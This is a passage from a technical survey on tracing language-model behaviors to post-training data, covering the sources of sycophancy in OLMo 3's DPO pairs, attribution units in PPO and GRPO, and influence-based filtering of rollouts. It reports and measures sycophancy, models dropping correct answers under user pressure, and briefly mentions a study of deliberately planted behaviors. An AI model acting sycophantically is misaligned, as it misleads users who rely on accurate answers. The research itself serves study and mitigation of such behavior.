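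Experiments that changed the source of the responses support this. Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised the sycophancy rate to more than a third, while reversing their labels cut it to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of teachers, the log-ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates.

Blank and colleagues also looked for obvious causes and found none. Only 4% of the pairs contain more than one turn of conversation, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. Chosen responses endorsed the user's position no more than rejected ones did, according to a language-model judge. These data are unlike those of Min and colleagues, who searched for planted sycophantic labels.

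### Spread out, or missed?

Most of this evidence concerns the dataset as a whole. Changing the teachers changes every response, so it can't show whether the effect comes from all the pairs or from a few thousand of them.

Blank and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the Qwen pairs. Sycophancy was 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 31% with 75,000, so 75,000 pairs were enough for nearly the full effect. This explains why filtering is hard. As with duplicate examples, removing some pairs changes little if others with the same effect remain. Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had come from the Qwen half, about 65,000 would have remained, and a random subset of that size should still give about 30%.

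But random subsets can't show whether sycophancy comes from many pairs or only a few. If only one pair in twenty mattered, a random subset would contain its share of those pairs, and sycophancy would still rise with the size of the subset. Distinguishing the two cases requires a ranking that finds the important pairs, and if the ranking fails, either case could still be true.

A second ranking method makes the diffuse explanation more convincing. Logit-linear selection ranks pairs by how much a system prompt telling the model to yield to social pressure raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. On the Tulu 2.5 preference dataset, training on the top 25,000 pairs made a model more sycophantic than training on random pairs. With the Qwen pairs, training on the top-ranked ones raised sycophancy by less than 3 points, and not at all with OLMo 3's own training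 settings. So the method can find influential pairs in some datasets, but it found almost none here.

The failure of the activation method is harder to interpret. The test is a short exchange about a multiple-choice question, while nearly all the training pairs have a single turn, so the assumption about similar texts is doubtful. Blank and colleagues also changed the method by taking the DPO responses' activations from the DPO model instead of the earlier one. Their behavior vector therefore mixes differences in what the models wrote with differences in how the two networks represent text. They chose the layer where the vector had the strongest causal effect on sycophancy, but a vector can steer a behavior without being much use for ranking the data that caused it.

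Another possibility is that training brings out a behavior the model had already learned. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied this in supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3. They ranked 25,000 training examples with probes, activation differences, a language-model judge and EK-FAC influence functions. For most of the behaviors they tested, removing the top 10% reduced the behavior no more than removing random examples did. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples tell someone that their feelings are valid, yet the model retrained after filtering said this as often as before. Training only on coding problems also produced many of the behaviors, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly put the model into an assistant role it had learned earlier.

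The judge and the probe did help when used to filter a mixed dataset. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 harmful financial-advice examples and 6,000 harmless conversations, and 18.7% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the 6,000 examples the judge ranked highest reduced this to zero, and removing those the probe ranked highest reduced it to 2.7%. Removing examples at random reduced it only to 13.9%.

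Filtering clearly reduced only one of their natural behaviors, refusal. OLMo 2's harmful compliance is also a change in refusal, so Goodfire may have chosen one of the easier behaviors to trace. A refusal is also easy to recognize in a single response, while a tendency to give in under pressure may not show up in ordinary answers.

However, pure elicitation doesn't fit the OLMo 3 sycophancy result well. Reversing the labels on the Qwen pairs, while keeping the same prompts and responses, moved sycophancy in the opposite direction, so the model was learning from the difference between the responses. The best current explanation is that many pairs each contribute a little, but it hasn't been ruled out that the effect comes from a smaller set that neither ranking could find.

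### What DPO did not change

Attribution to DPO pairs can explain only what DPO changed. It cannot explain behavior, even bad behavior, that was the same before and after DPO.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models (OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B). On three benchmarks, the models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their later scores. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

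This seems to contradict the jump from 12% to 32% in OLMo 3, but the result depends on what one measures. The table's first two rows come from Blank and colleagues and the other three from Yang and colleagues.

| Sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 12.5% | 31.6% |
| Drops it when the user names a wrong answer | 97.5% | 96.7% |
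| Drops it under a series of rebuttals | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 83.9% | 87.9% |

DPO pairs could account for the 19-point rise in the first row. In the second row, the model gives in almost every time, but it did so before DPO as well, so the causes of that behavior must lie in earlier training.

Yang and colleagues also projected the training data from each stage onto a sycophancy direction. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used far more data than preference training. They present this as suggestive evidence, not causal evidence, and the probe results above justify that caution.

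In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined whether preference data favors agreement with the user. In Anthropic-HH, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In a newer dataset, Community Alignment, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, so even good labels could teach a model to associate agreement with reward.

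Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect that arises after training, from the prompt. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The profile doesn't change the model's parameters, so comparing checkpoints from before and after DPO would miss this increase unless the test prompts included such profiles.

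## What counts as a training example when the model generates its own data?

Before a PPO or GRPO run, only the prompts and the rule for scoring responses exist, because the policy generates the responses during training. To trace a behavior, the analyst first has to decide whether to remove a token, a response, a prompt or the scoring rule. These choices can lead to very different conclusions about the same run.

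### The PPO objective

PPO alternates between generating and training. The current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generates a batch of rollouts, and the optimizer takes several gradient steps on that batch before the policy generates the next one. In a language model, the state $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a$ is the next token. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, give the core objective, which training maximizes, as

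$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)}\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\Big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}.$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, so it equals 1 at the first gradient step on each batch. The advantage $\hat A$ estimates how much better the token turned out than a baseline, which usually comes from a second network trained to predict future reward. The clip function limits how far one batch can move the policy. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by more than 20% if its advantage is negative.

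Within those limits, the gradient of a token's term is $\rho\,\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, which is the gradient supervised fine-tuning would use to make the token more likely, multiplied by the ratio $\rho$ and the advantage $\hat A$. The ratio changes as the policy is updated, so the same token can have a large gradient on the first pass through the batch and none on the third, if its ratio has moved outside the limits.

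### The GRPO advantage

GRPO needs no baseline network. It samples $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, scores them, and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in rollout $i$ gets the same advantage. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the objective that applies PPO's clipped term to each token. It averages these terms over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group, and subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model.

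If all the rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward, the numerator of each advantage and the standard deviation are both zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) explains. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the policy learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt.

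### Rollouts in a group depend on each other

Suppose a policy tries a math problem four times and succeeds once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The table shows how removing or rescoring one rollout changes the group. The standard deviation follows the definition in *ViRA* (2026), which divides by the number of rollouts. A rollout's weight is its advantage divided by the group size, because GRPO averages over the group.

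| Rewards | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (original) | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| 1, 0, 0 (one failure removed) | 1.41 | −0.71 | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| 0, 0, 0 (success removed) | none left | 0 | none left | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 (one failure rescored as a success) | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

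Removing a failed rollout lowers the successful rollout's advantage but slightly raises its weight, because the average now covers three rollouts instead of four. Removing the successful rollout eliminates the whole update. Gradient tracing would not capture these effects, because it scores one term and holds the others fixed. It would give the successful rollout a weight of 0.43 and leave the three failed rollouts' terms in place, still pushing the policy away from their responses.

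*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a formula that makes this dependence explicit. It leaves out the standard deviation and compares each reward with the average of the others. If $\psi_i$ is the gradient of rollout $i$'s log-probability, collecting the terms of this formula in pairs gives

$$\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<k}(r_i-r_k)(\psi_i-\psi_k).$$

Pairs of rollouts with equal rewards contribute nothing. Each pair of a success and a failure contributes the difference between their gradients, which is also the form of the vector $d$ in DPO. The example has three such pairs, and removing the success deletes all of them, while removing a failure deletes only one. Dividing by the standard deviation makes each rollout's contribution depend even more on the others, because the standard deviation changes with every reward in the group.

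### Six possible units

The table lists the units that an analyst could remove from a run.

| Unit | Effect of removal | Who would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Token, or state-action record | The loss loses one term, but the rest of the response still trains the policy | A researcher looking for bad advantage estimates |
| One occurrence in a minibatch | One gradient step omits the record, but other passes over the batch keep it | An engineer filtering data during training |
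| Rollout | The policy never trains on that response, and in GRPO the rest of its group gets new advantages | Someone looking for the source of a behavior |
| Group of rollouts | Training skips one visit to a prompt | An engineer deciding how to spend sampling compute |
| Prompt | The policy never attempts it during training | A data owner, an auditor or a dataset curator |
| Reward rule or verifier | Rewards and advantages change throughout the run | A developer who suspects a faulty grader |

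Hu and colleagues attribute behavior to individual records in PPO's buffer. In a language model, deleting the record for one token leaves that token in the text, so the later tokens still follow it and their advantages stay the same. Deleting a record therefore tests the effect of training on that token, not what would have happened if the policy had written something else.

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller unit, one occurrence of a record in one minibatch. If PPO makes four passes over a batch, each record has four occurrences, and removing one leaves the other three. An estimate for a single occurrence can be precise, but most people want to know the influence of the whole response. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) looks for the rollouts from which a model learned a deliberately planted behavior. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses attribution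 to filter PPO's buffer.

Groups and prompts are easy to confuse because each group belongs to a single prompt, but a run may return to the same prompt many times. *Prompt replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) proposes saving prompts that the policy answers correctly about half the time, which produce the largest advantages on average, and generating new responses to them later. Removing one group from such a run leaves the later visits to its prompt in place.

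The prompt may be the only unit available to someone outside the company that trained the model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers the owner of a private set of problems who suspects that a developer trained on it. The owner cannot look for a known training response, because the model generated its own responses during training. The method instead compares how often the released model and its earlier checkpoint solve each prompt, and how much their responses differ. It reaches an AUC of about 0.8, but it works less well on prompts that the earlier model already solved. Such a prompt may have been in the training data without teaching the model much, so even a perfect membership test would not measure influence.

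Training needs some reward, so an analyst has to replace the reward rule rather than remove it. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced correct rewards with random ones when training Qwen2.5-7B. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 71.0% with correct rewards and to 57.5% with random ones, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on whether the rewards were right. On SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the same model went from 1.5% to 42.6% with correct rewards but only to 10.2% with random ones.

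### Three ways to "remove this rollout"

Even after choosing the rollout as the unit, an analyst could run three different experiments.

The first is to repeat the training run without the rollout but keep the later rollouts as recorded. The parameters change at the step where the rollout was used, and this change carries through the later updates. In RL-IF, Liu and colleagues call this the *optimization effect*. Unrolled differentiation tracks this kind of influence in supervised training. But in reinforcement learning the replay becomes artificial, because the altered policy trains on responses that a different policy generated.

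The second is to remove the rollout and let the altered policy generate its own responses from then on. This adds the *sampling effect*, the rollout's influence on the data the policy generates later. Suppose a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, and training on one successful rollout raises this to 20%. With groups of four, the chance that the next group contains at least one success rises from 34% to 59%. Without the first success, the next group would probably contain only failures, and the policy would learn nothing from it. A replay with fixed rollouts would miss this effect, because any later successes would still be in the data.

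Liu and colleagues base their definition of leave-one-out on this second experiment. If $\theta_T$ is the final policy and $\theta_T^{-z}$ is the final policy after removing occurrence $z$ and regenerating the later data, the effect on a target function $f$ is

$$f(\theta_T^{-z})-f(\theta_T).$$

This comes closest to the everyday question of what would have happened without the rollout, but it is even harder to measure than in supervised training. Using the same random seeds helps only until the policies choose different tokens. The responses can then diverge completely, so the analyst has to average over many reruns to detect the effect of one rollout. Liu and colleagues found in their control experiments that the sampling effect added little to their estimates, but the example above shows why that may not hold when successes are rare.

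The third experiment keeps the rollout and changes its reward. This is the right experiment for a suspected grading error, because a correct grader would have given the response a different score and left it in the group. In the last row of the group table, rescoring a failure as a success changes its weight from −0.14 to 0.25 and cuts the original success's weight from 0.43 to 0.25. Removing the failure would have raised the original success's weight. As with flipping a preference label, the effect of a correction can't be inferred from an estimate of the effect of removal. The analyst still has to decide whether to keep or regenerate the later rollouts.

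### One prompt and two million rollouts

The number of training examples in a run can differ greatly depending on whether one counts prompts or rollouts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by GRPO on one math problem. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it. To fill each batch, they copied the prompt 128 times and sampled eight responses to each copy, so each step used 1,024 rollouts and a run of 2,000 steps generated about two million.

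If each prompt counts as a training example, this run has only one, and it gets credit for the entire improvement. But removing that prompt from the set of 1,209 would probably change almost nothing, because many others could replace it. Wang and colleagues trained on 14 problems, one at a time, and 12 of them raised accuracy by at least 28 points. The two exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer key and one that the model almost never solved.

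If each rollout counts as a training example, the run has two million examples, and they don't contribute equally. The policy learned to solve its training problem almost every time within 100 steps, but test performance kept improving. For one problem, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Suppose the policy gets 99% of its responses right during this period. Only about 10 of the 128 groups in each step then contain a failure, and every advantage in the other groups is zero. In a group of eight with one failure, the failure has an advantage of −2.65 and each success has 0.38. The reward signal late in training therefore depends entirely on a few wrong answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that these errors continue because of an extra loss term that encourages varied output. A prompt-level score can't distinguish between these rollouts,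 because they all have the same prompt.

The reward rule is another answer. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any response whose final answer the grader could read, whether or not it was correct, training on the 1,209 problems raised accuracy to 65.0%. Better formatting therefore can't explain 8.6 points of the 37.6-point gain. The content of the prompt also mattered somewhat. Training on a prompt that asked only for the cube root of 2048, the hardest step of one training problem, raised accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% for the full problem.

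Some of the improvement didn't need training. Wang and colleagues gave the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B the full problem and a model-written solution as a worked example in its prompt. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after reinforcement learning on that problem.

### Later tests of single-prompt training

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and tasks. They chose two prompts at random and a third by Wang and colleagues' method, which selects the problems whose success rate varies most during an earlier training run. The table shows accuracy in percent.

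| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 32.5 | 1.5 |
| Selected prompt | 65.2 | 30.3 | 0.8 |
| Random prompts, trained separately | 58.7 and 63.0 | 30.5 and 33.1 | 0.8 and 2.4 |
| Full dataset | 71.0 | 38.6 | 42.6 |

Training on one prompt was nearly enough for Qwen on mathematics but useless for Llama on mathematics and for Qwen on logic puzzles. Selecting the prompt carefully was not consistently better than picking one at random.

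Qwen may have seen some of the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 21.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. But Wu and colleagues don't think this explains the result. On puzzles about mathematical operations, where neither model could reproduce the rest of any problem, training on the selected prompt raised Qwen's accuracy from 27.2% to 69.2%. They conclude that one prompt can bring out an ability the model already has but is not enough to teach it an unfamiliar task.

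Rahman and colleagues found a similar difference with eight prompts. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points before its training reward leveled off, while Llama-3.2-3B gained 10.8. The Llama models needed at least 512 prompts to generalize well. A prompt's leave-one-out effect therefore depends on the model as well as on the rest of the dataset, and nearly every prompt is replaceable for a model that can learn from almost any math problem.

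Other researchers doubt that the original setup suits the study of training data. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained on one prompt and 15.8 when trained with random rewards. Baroian and Berger warn against using Qwen2.5-Math as the only test model for this reason. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least improve a model more than a few worked examples in the prompt do without training. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), however, reports that training on one specially written problem combining several subjects improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology more than training on larger datasets did.

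### What a run has to save

An analyst can return to a supervised training dataset years later, but reinforcement learning rollouts exist only if someone saves them. Hu and colleagues' records are a good starting point for what to log. Each record contains the state, action, reward, log-probability, estimated value and advantage.

Computing a rollout's gradient requires its exact tokens. The log-probabilities recorded at sampling form the denominator of $\rho$, which determines whether clipping removed a token's gradient. Rewards are enough to reconstruct GRPO's advantages if the log also records which rollouts formed each group. PPO's advantages depend on the state of the baseline network when they were computed, so saving them directly is safer. The order of the minibatches shows which parameters each rollout affected. An exact replay also needs the optimizer's state and the random seeds.

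Text takes up much less space than checkpoints. Wang and colleagues limited responses to 3,072 tokens. Even if all two million responses had reached that limit, storing an ID and a log-probability for each token, at four bytes each, would take about 50 gigabytes. They saved a checkpoint every 20 steps. At two bytes per parameter, 100 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model take about 300 gigabytes. Saving one after each of the eight gradient updates in every step would take 48 terabytes, so gradient tracing has to rely on a few checkpoints here too.

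Log-probabilities recomputed from a saved checkpoint may also differ from those used in training, because of small differences in how software stores the model. Wang and colleagues' training software saved a copy of the model before any training, and that copy scored 39.6% on MATH500, while the version they had downloaded scored 36.0%. They attribute the gap to numerical precision.

Public releases make some of this work possible. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked OLMo-2-1B across 13 checkpoints of its reinforcement learning and found that accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Checkpoints like these show when a behavior appeared, and anyone with the prompts can use them to generate responses similar to those in the original run. Wang and colleagues released their code, model and data, and Nautiyal released the code and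 data for the planted-behavior experiments. Rerunning the code can produce complete logs, but only for a new run with different rollouts. To identify the responses that trained an existing model, an analyst needs the logs from the original run.

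## How is a rollout's influence measured within one round of training?

In PPO, the policy generates its own training data over a run, but the buffer of rollouts it trains on is fixed within each round. Hu and colleagues therefore apply gradient tracing to one round at a time. They estimate how much each record in the buffer contributed to that round's change in the policy, and ignore its effect on the data of later rounds.

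In their control tasks, each record covers one action in one state, and its score is a sum over the gradient steps of the round that used it:

$$I_i=\sum_{j:\,z_i\in\mathcal B_j}\nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_j,z_i).$$

Here $\mathcal B_j$ is the minibatch at step $j$, $f$ is the target function and $\mathcal L$ is the PPO objective. Training maximizes $\mathcal L$, so a positive score means that the record increased the target. The target for explaining a particular action $a$ in state $s$ is $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. Explaining the policy's overall performance requires a target that is a proxy for return, the total reward of an episode.

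### A stand-in for return

Expected return is the obvious choice, but it is hard to use. It is an average over episodes played by the current policy, so there is no fixed validation set, and in principle every gradient step requires new episodes. Returns are also noisy. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and succeeds once in 20 attempts, most episodes return 0 however good their individual moves were.

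Hu and colleagues replace it with a surrogate:

$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A(s,a)\big].$$

The states and actions come from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the advantages $\hat A$ are less noisy than raw returns. Raising this surrogate makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. At the reference policy's parameters, the surrogate's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of expected return, if the advantages are accurate and the task has no discounting. Further from those parameters, the two directions no longer match. The surrogate can also grow without limit as the probability of a bad action approaches zero, while the return stays bounded, so a change in the surrogate doesn't measure how much the return changed.

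Hu and colleagues use the policy at the start of the round as the reference policy. This lets the buffer also serve as the validation set, so they need no extra episodes.

### The buffer judges itself

Under this choice, a record counts as harmful when its gradient points against the average gradient over the buffer. This is easiest to see at the first gradient step, where record $i$ has gradient $u_i=\hat A_i\nabla\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ and the target gradient is the buffer average $\bar u$. The record's score is then $u_i\cdot\bar u$, which is negative when the angle between the two gradients exceeds 90 degrees.

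Suppose a policy with one parameter goes left or right with equal probability, and right is the better move. The buffer has ten records, five of each move, with true advantages of $+1$ for right and $-1$ for left. With correct estimates, every record pushes the policy toward right by 0.5. The table shows what happens if the critic, the network that estimates advantages, assigns a negative advantage to some of the moves to the right.

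| Error in the buffer | Average push | Score of a correct record | Score of a wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One advantage of −2 | 0.35 | 0.175 | −0.35 |
| Four advantages of −2 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| One advantage of −12 | −0.15 | −0.075 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the score correctly identifies the mistake. In the second, the wrong records are still a minority, but they outweigh the others, so filtering would delete the good data. In the third, one bad record is enough, because it dominates the average it is compared with.

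The mean of all the scores is $\|\bar u\|^2$, which is never negative. So a buffer never looks harmful on average by this measure, even in a round that makes the policy worse.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, explicitly state the assumption that most gradients in a batch point in a useful direction. Their method scores each training unit by its agreement with the batch's mean gradient, and they call the problem in the table's third row self-protection. Leaving a unit's own gradient out of the mean removes this problem and gives the bad record a score of −3. When they ran DPO with 40% of the training pairs corrupted, this change raised final accuracy on held-out comparisons from 44.1% to 52.0%. It made no improvement when they trained a model on grade-school math with GRPO (54.2% against 54.8%), so how much self-protection matters depends on the data.

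### What a clipped record's score means

*KLip-PPO* (2026) derives that a record's gradient is exactly zero once its probability ratio passes the clipping limit on the side its advantage favors. A zero term in the sum means that the record had no direct effect on that gradient step, but it may have been useful in earlier ones. In the control experiments, each buffer gets ten passes, and a record that reaches the limit after two of them contributes eight zeros, possibly because its own earlier gradients moved the ratio there. Other records can also push it over the limit. FrozenLake, a task in which an agent crosses a small grid without falling into holes, has at most 64 combinations of square and move, so a buffer of 2,048 records holds at least 32 copies of each on average. Copies share the same probability ratio. If one is deleted, the others may still push the probability to the limit,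 in which case the deletion changes almost nothing even though the deleted record had a positive score.

For filtering during training, Hu and colleagues compute the scores only once, at the start of the round, which avoids an extra training pass. But no record is clipped at that point, so they score every record as if it would keep contributing to the gradient through all ten passes.

### Harmful records and wrong advantages

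Hu and colleagues looked at the records with the most negative scores for the return surrogate. In FrozenLake, these were often moves away from the goal with a positive estimated advantage, or good moves with a negative one. In some of the MiniGrid records, the agent, which sees only part of the room, drifted away from the goal and got credit for it.

They checked this in FrozenLake by estimating the true advantage from many episodes and comparing it with the value used in training. Many of the harmful records had the wrong sign, and the errors were large. The product of the two advantages fell steadily from the most helpful records to the most harmful. (The paper's text describes a negative correlation with influence, but the plot shows one with rank, where rank 1 is the most helpful.)

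This is because, as in the toy buffer, a record with the wrong sign pushes the policy in the opposite direction from similar records with the right sign. The score detects this conflict without the true advantage, which usually takes too much computation to estimate. When Hu and colleagues instead removed records whose signs they estimated to be wrong, the results matched influence filtering in FrozenLake but were worse than ordinary PPO in MiniGrid, where the agent rarely visits the same state often enough for a good estimate.

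### Three phases in learning an action

Hu and colleagues used the log-probability of an action as the target to study how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were those where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, almost regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came mainly from similar situations, with another vehicle close ahead. Near convergence, most influence scores were close to zero and the ranking was mostly noise.

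The change was measured by linking records from similar states and computing how much their scores differed. The differences were large at first, fell sharply in the middle phase and then stayed low with small fluctuations. Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-link arm, showed the same pattern.

The link between action and advantage is partly built into the formula, since a record's gradient is its advantage times the gradient of its action's log-probability. The clustering is more informative. An untrained network represents most states similarly, so training on one changes the action probabilities in all of them. As the network learns to distinguish states, a record's effect becomes more local. The last phase suggests that the top records in a run's final buffer may mean very little, which is a problem for anyone who has only that buffer.

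### Filtering the buffer during training

Hu and colleagues tested whether the scores are useful by removing all records with negative scores from a single round, retraining from the same starting policy and comparing the returns. Removing these records mostly improved returns, while removing a similar number at random mostly lowered them. One of the exceptions was a round of the driving task in which ordinary PPO was itself getting worse, as one would expect if the buffer's average push was unreliable.

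In every round, iterative influence-based filtering (IIF) scores the buffer, drops a fraction of the negative records, trains on the rest and uses the new policy to collect the next buffer. The last column of the table shows how much less computing time IIF needed to match ordinary PPO's best return, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Share of negative records dropped | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
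| FrozenLake | 50% | 31% |
| Acrobot | 50% | 55% |
| MiniGrid | 12.5% | 72% |
| Highway driving | 50% | 60% |
| LunarLander | 12.5% | 44% |
| BipedalWalker | 6.25% | 29% |

IIF also cut the number of training rounds by 20–67% and reached a higher final return than PPO on almost every task. Random filtering did worse than no filtering, so the gains don't come from training on less data.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because Hu and colleagues tried dropping several different shares of the negative records and chose the share separately for each task. In LunarLander, dropping 12.5% of the negative records saved an average of 28% of the rounds, while dropping half saved only 10%. Dropping all of them often made training slower or less stable, probably because the effects of records don't simply add up.

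Liu and colleagues, a group that includes four of the original authors, tested IIF again on six tasks, three of them new, using a version of PPO with a KL penalty instead of clipping. IIF needed 14–47% less data than PPO to reach nearly the same performance. It was also faster on four tasks, but took 10% longer on one and 33% longer on FrozenLake. Jia and colleagues, who are independent of both papers, found that all methods ended with similar returns on the MiniGrid task from the original study. On a harder one, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, their own method clearly beat both IIF and PPO.

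### Making a language model less toxic

Hu and colleagues also used IIF to train GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to continue toxic prompts without toxic language. The reward came from a toxicity classifier. They scored whole responses instead of single tokens, so they changed the target to the log-probability of the full response, weighted by the advantage at its last token, where the model receives the classifier's reward.

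IIF dropped about half the responses in each round, which cut the time per round from 88 seconds to 45, including about two seconds for scoring. IIF matched the final result of ordinary PPO in a third of the rounds and a sixth of the time, and reached a better result in about a quarter of the time. It also improved results on different prompts with a different classifier.

The change of target was essential here. With the original token-level surrogate, IIF improved faster than PPO at first but leveled off at about the same toxicity. A large part of the speed-up comes from training on half as much data. Liu and colleagues dropped only 10% in their version, and the speed ratios they report suggest that IIF was roughly 1.5 times as fast as PPO, not four times.

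### Scoring reasoning against worked solutions

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* scores rollouts against outside data instead of against the buffer they belong to. Its method, I-PPO, computes the gradient of the ordinary supervised loss on a validation set of questions with worked solutions. A rollout's score is the dot product of this gradient with the gradient of the rollout's PPO loss. I-PPO drops every rollout with a negative score and weights the others in proportion to their scores.

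At the start of a round, the policy part of this score is

$$\hat A\;\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y_{\text{val}}\mid x_{\text{val}}),$$

averaged over the validation solutions (for simplicity, with one advantage for the whole response). A rollout scores well if it earned a positive advantage and training on it would make the worked solutions more likely. It also scores well if it earned a negative advantage and resembles them so little that making it less likely helps. The target is therefore imitation of the worked solutions, and correctness enters only through the advantage.

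The experiments tested five models of one to eight billion parameters on three mathematics datasets, one dataset of olympiad physics problems, and one of multiple-choice questions about everyday behavior. Each model wrote eight answers per question. Averaged over all 25 combinations of model and dataset, I-PPO raised the share of correct answers by 7.4 percentage points over PPO, with gains between 3.2 and 12.6. The accuracy of a majority vote rose by 3.5 points, and the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose by 2.1. So I-PPO mostly made the models more reliable on questions they could already solve some of the time.

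The gains are probably real, but the comparison is not quite even because I-PPO uses the worked solutions at every round, while PPO and GRPO learn only from whether the final answer is right. An obvious control would be PPO with some supervised training on the same solutions. The reported standard errors also come from running each trained model five times, so they do not appear to include variation between training runs. On the smallest model, though, I-PPO beat random removal of half the buffer, which is good evidence that the scores are informative.

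Scoring takes 0.12 seconds per rollout, or about a minute for a buffer of 512. I-PPO makes up this time later, because more rollouts get negative scores as training proceeds and the buffer shrinks. Training stops when no rollouts with positive scores are left. The scores also cluster around zero by then, as in the last phase of the driving task, so some of the late filtering may be close to random.

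### Does a negative score mean faulty reasoning?

A reward for the final answer can't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky one. To test whether influence can distinguish them, *Learning from the Right Rollouts* had GPT-4o look for broken logic, nonsense and skipped steps in the reasoning of rollouts that answered mathematics problems correctly. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels in 93% of a sample of 100.

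| Model | Flagged, negative score | Flagged, positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Rho 1B | 41% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 14% |
| Phi-3 4B | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 12% |

Flagged reasoning was about twice as common among rollouts with negative scores. The paper concludes that influence can act as a reward for good reasoning without a separately trained model, but this overstates the case because most of the flagged rollouts only skip steps. In one, the ratio of cats to dogs is 2:3, there are 14 cats, and the model goes straight to 21 dogs. That solution is good, but it is shorter than the worked solutions the score rewards. Broken logic was much rarer. For Llama, it appeared in 2.1% of the correct answers with negative scores and 0.8% of those with positive scores.

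GPT-4o found no flaw in 59% to 75% of the correct answers with negative scores. Filtering can still work with that many false positives because the next round supplies new rollouts. But someone who used a negative score to conclude that a particular rollout's reasoning was bad would usually be wrong.

### What better training proves

Filtering only requires the discarded records to be worse than the rest on average. The results above meet this standard, and random filtering is the right control for it, but that control needs many runs. In Jia and colleagues' math experiment with GRPO, discarding 5% of the rollouts at random raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 52.1%, while discarding 10% lowered it to 45.1%. Results varied so much between seeds that a useless score could look good in a single run.

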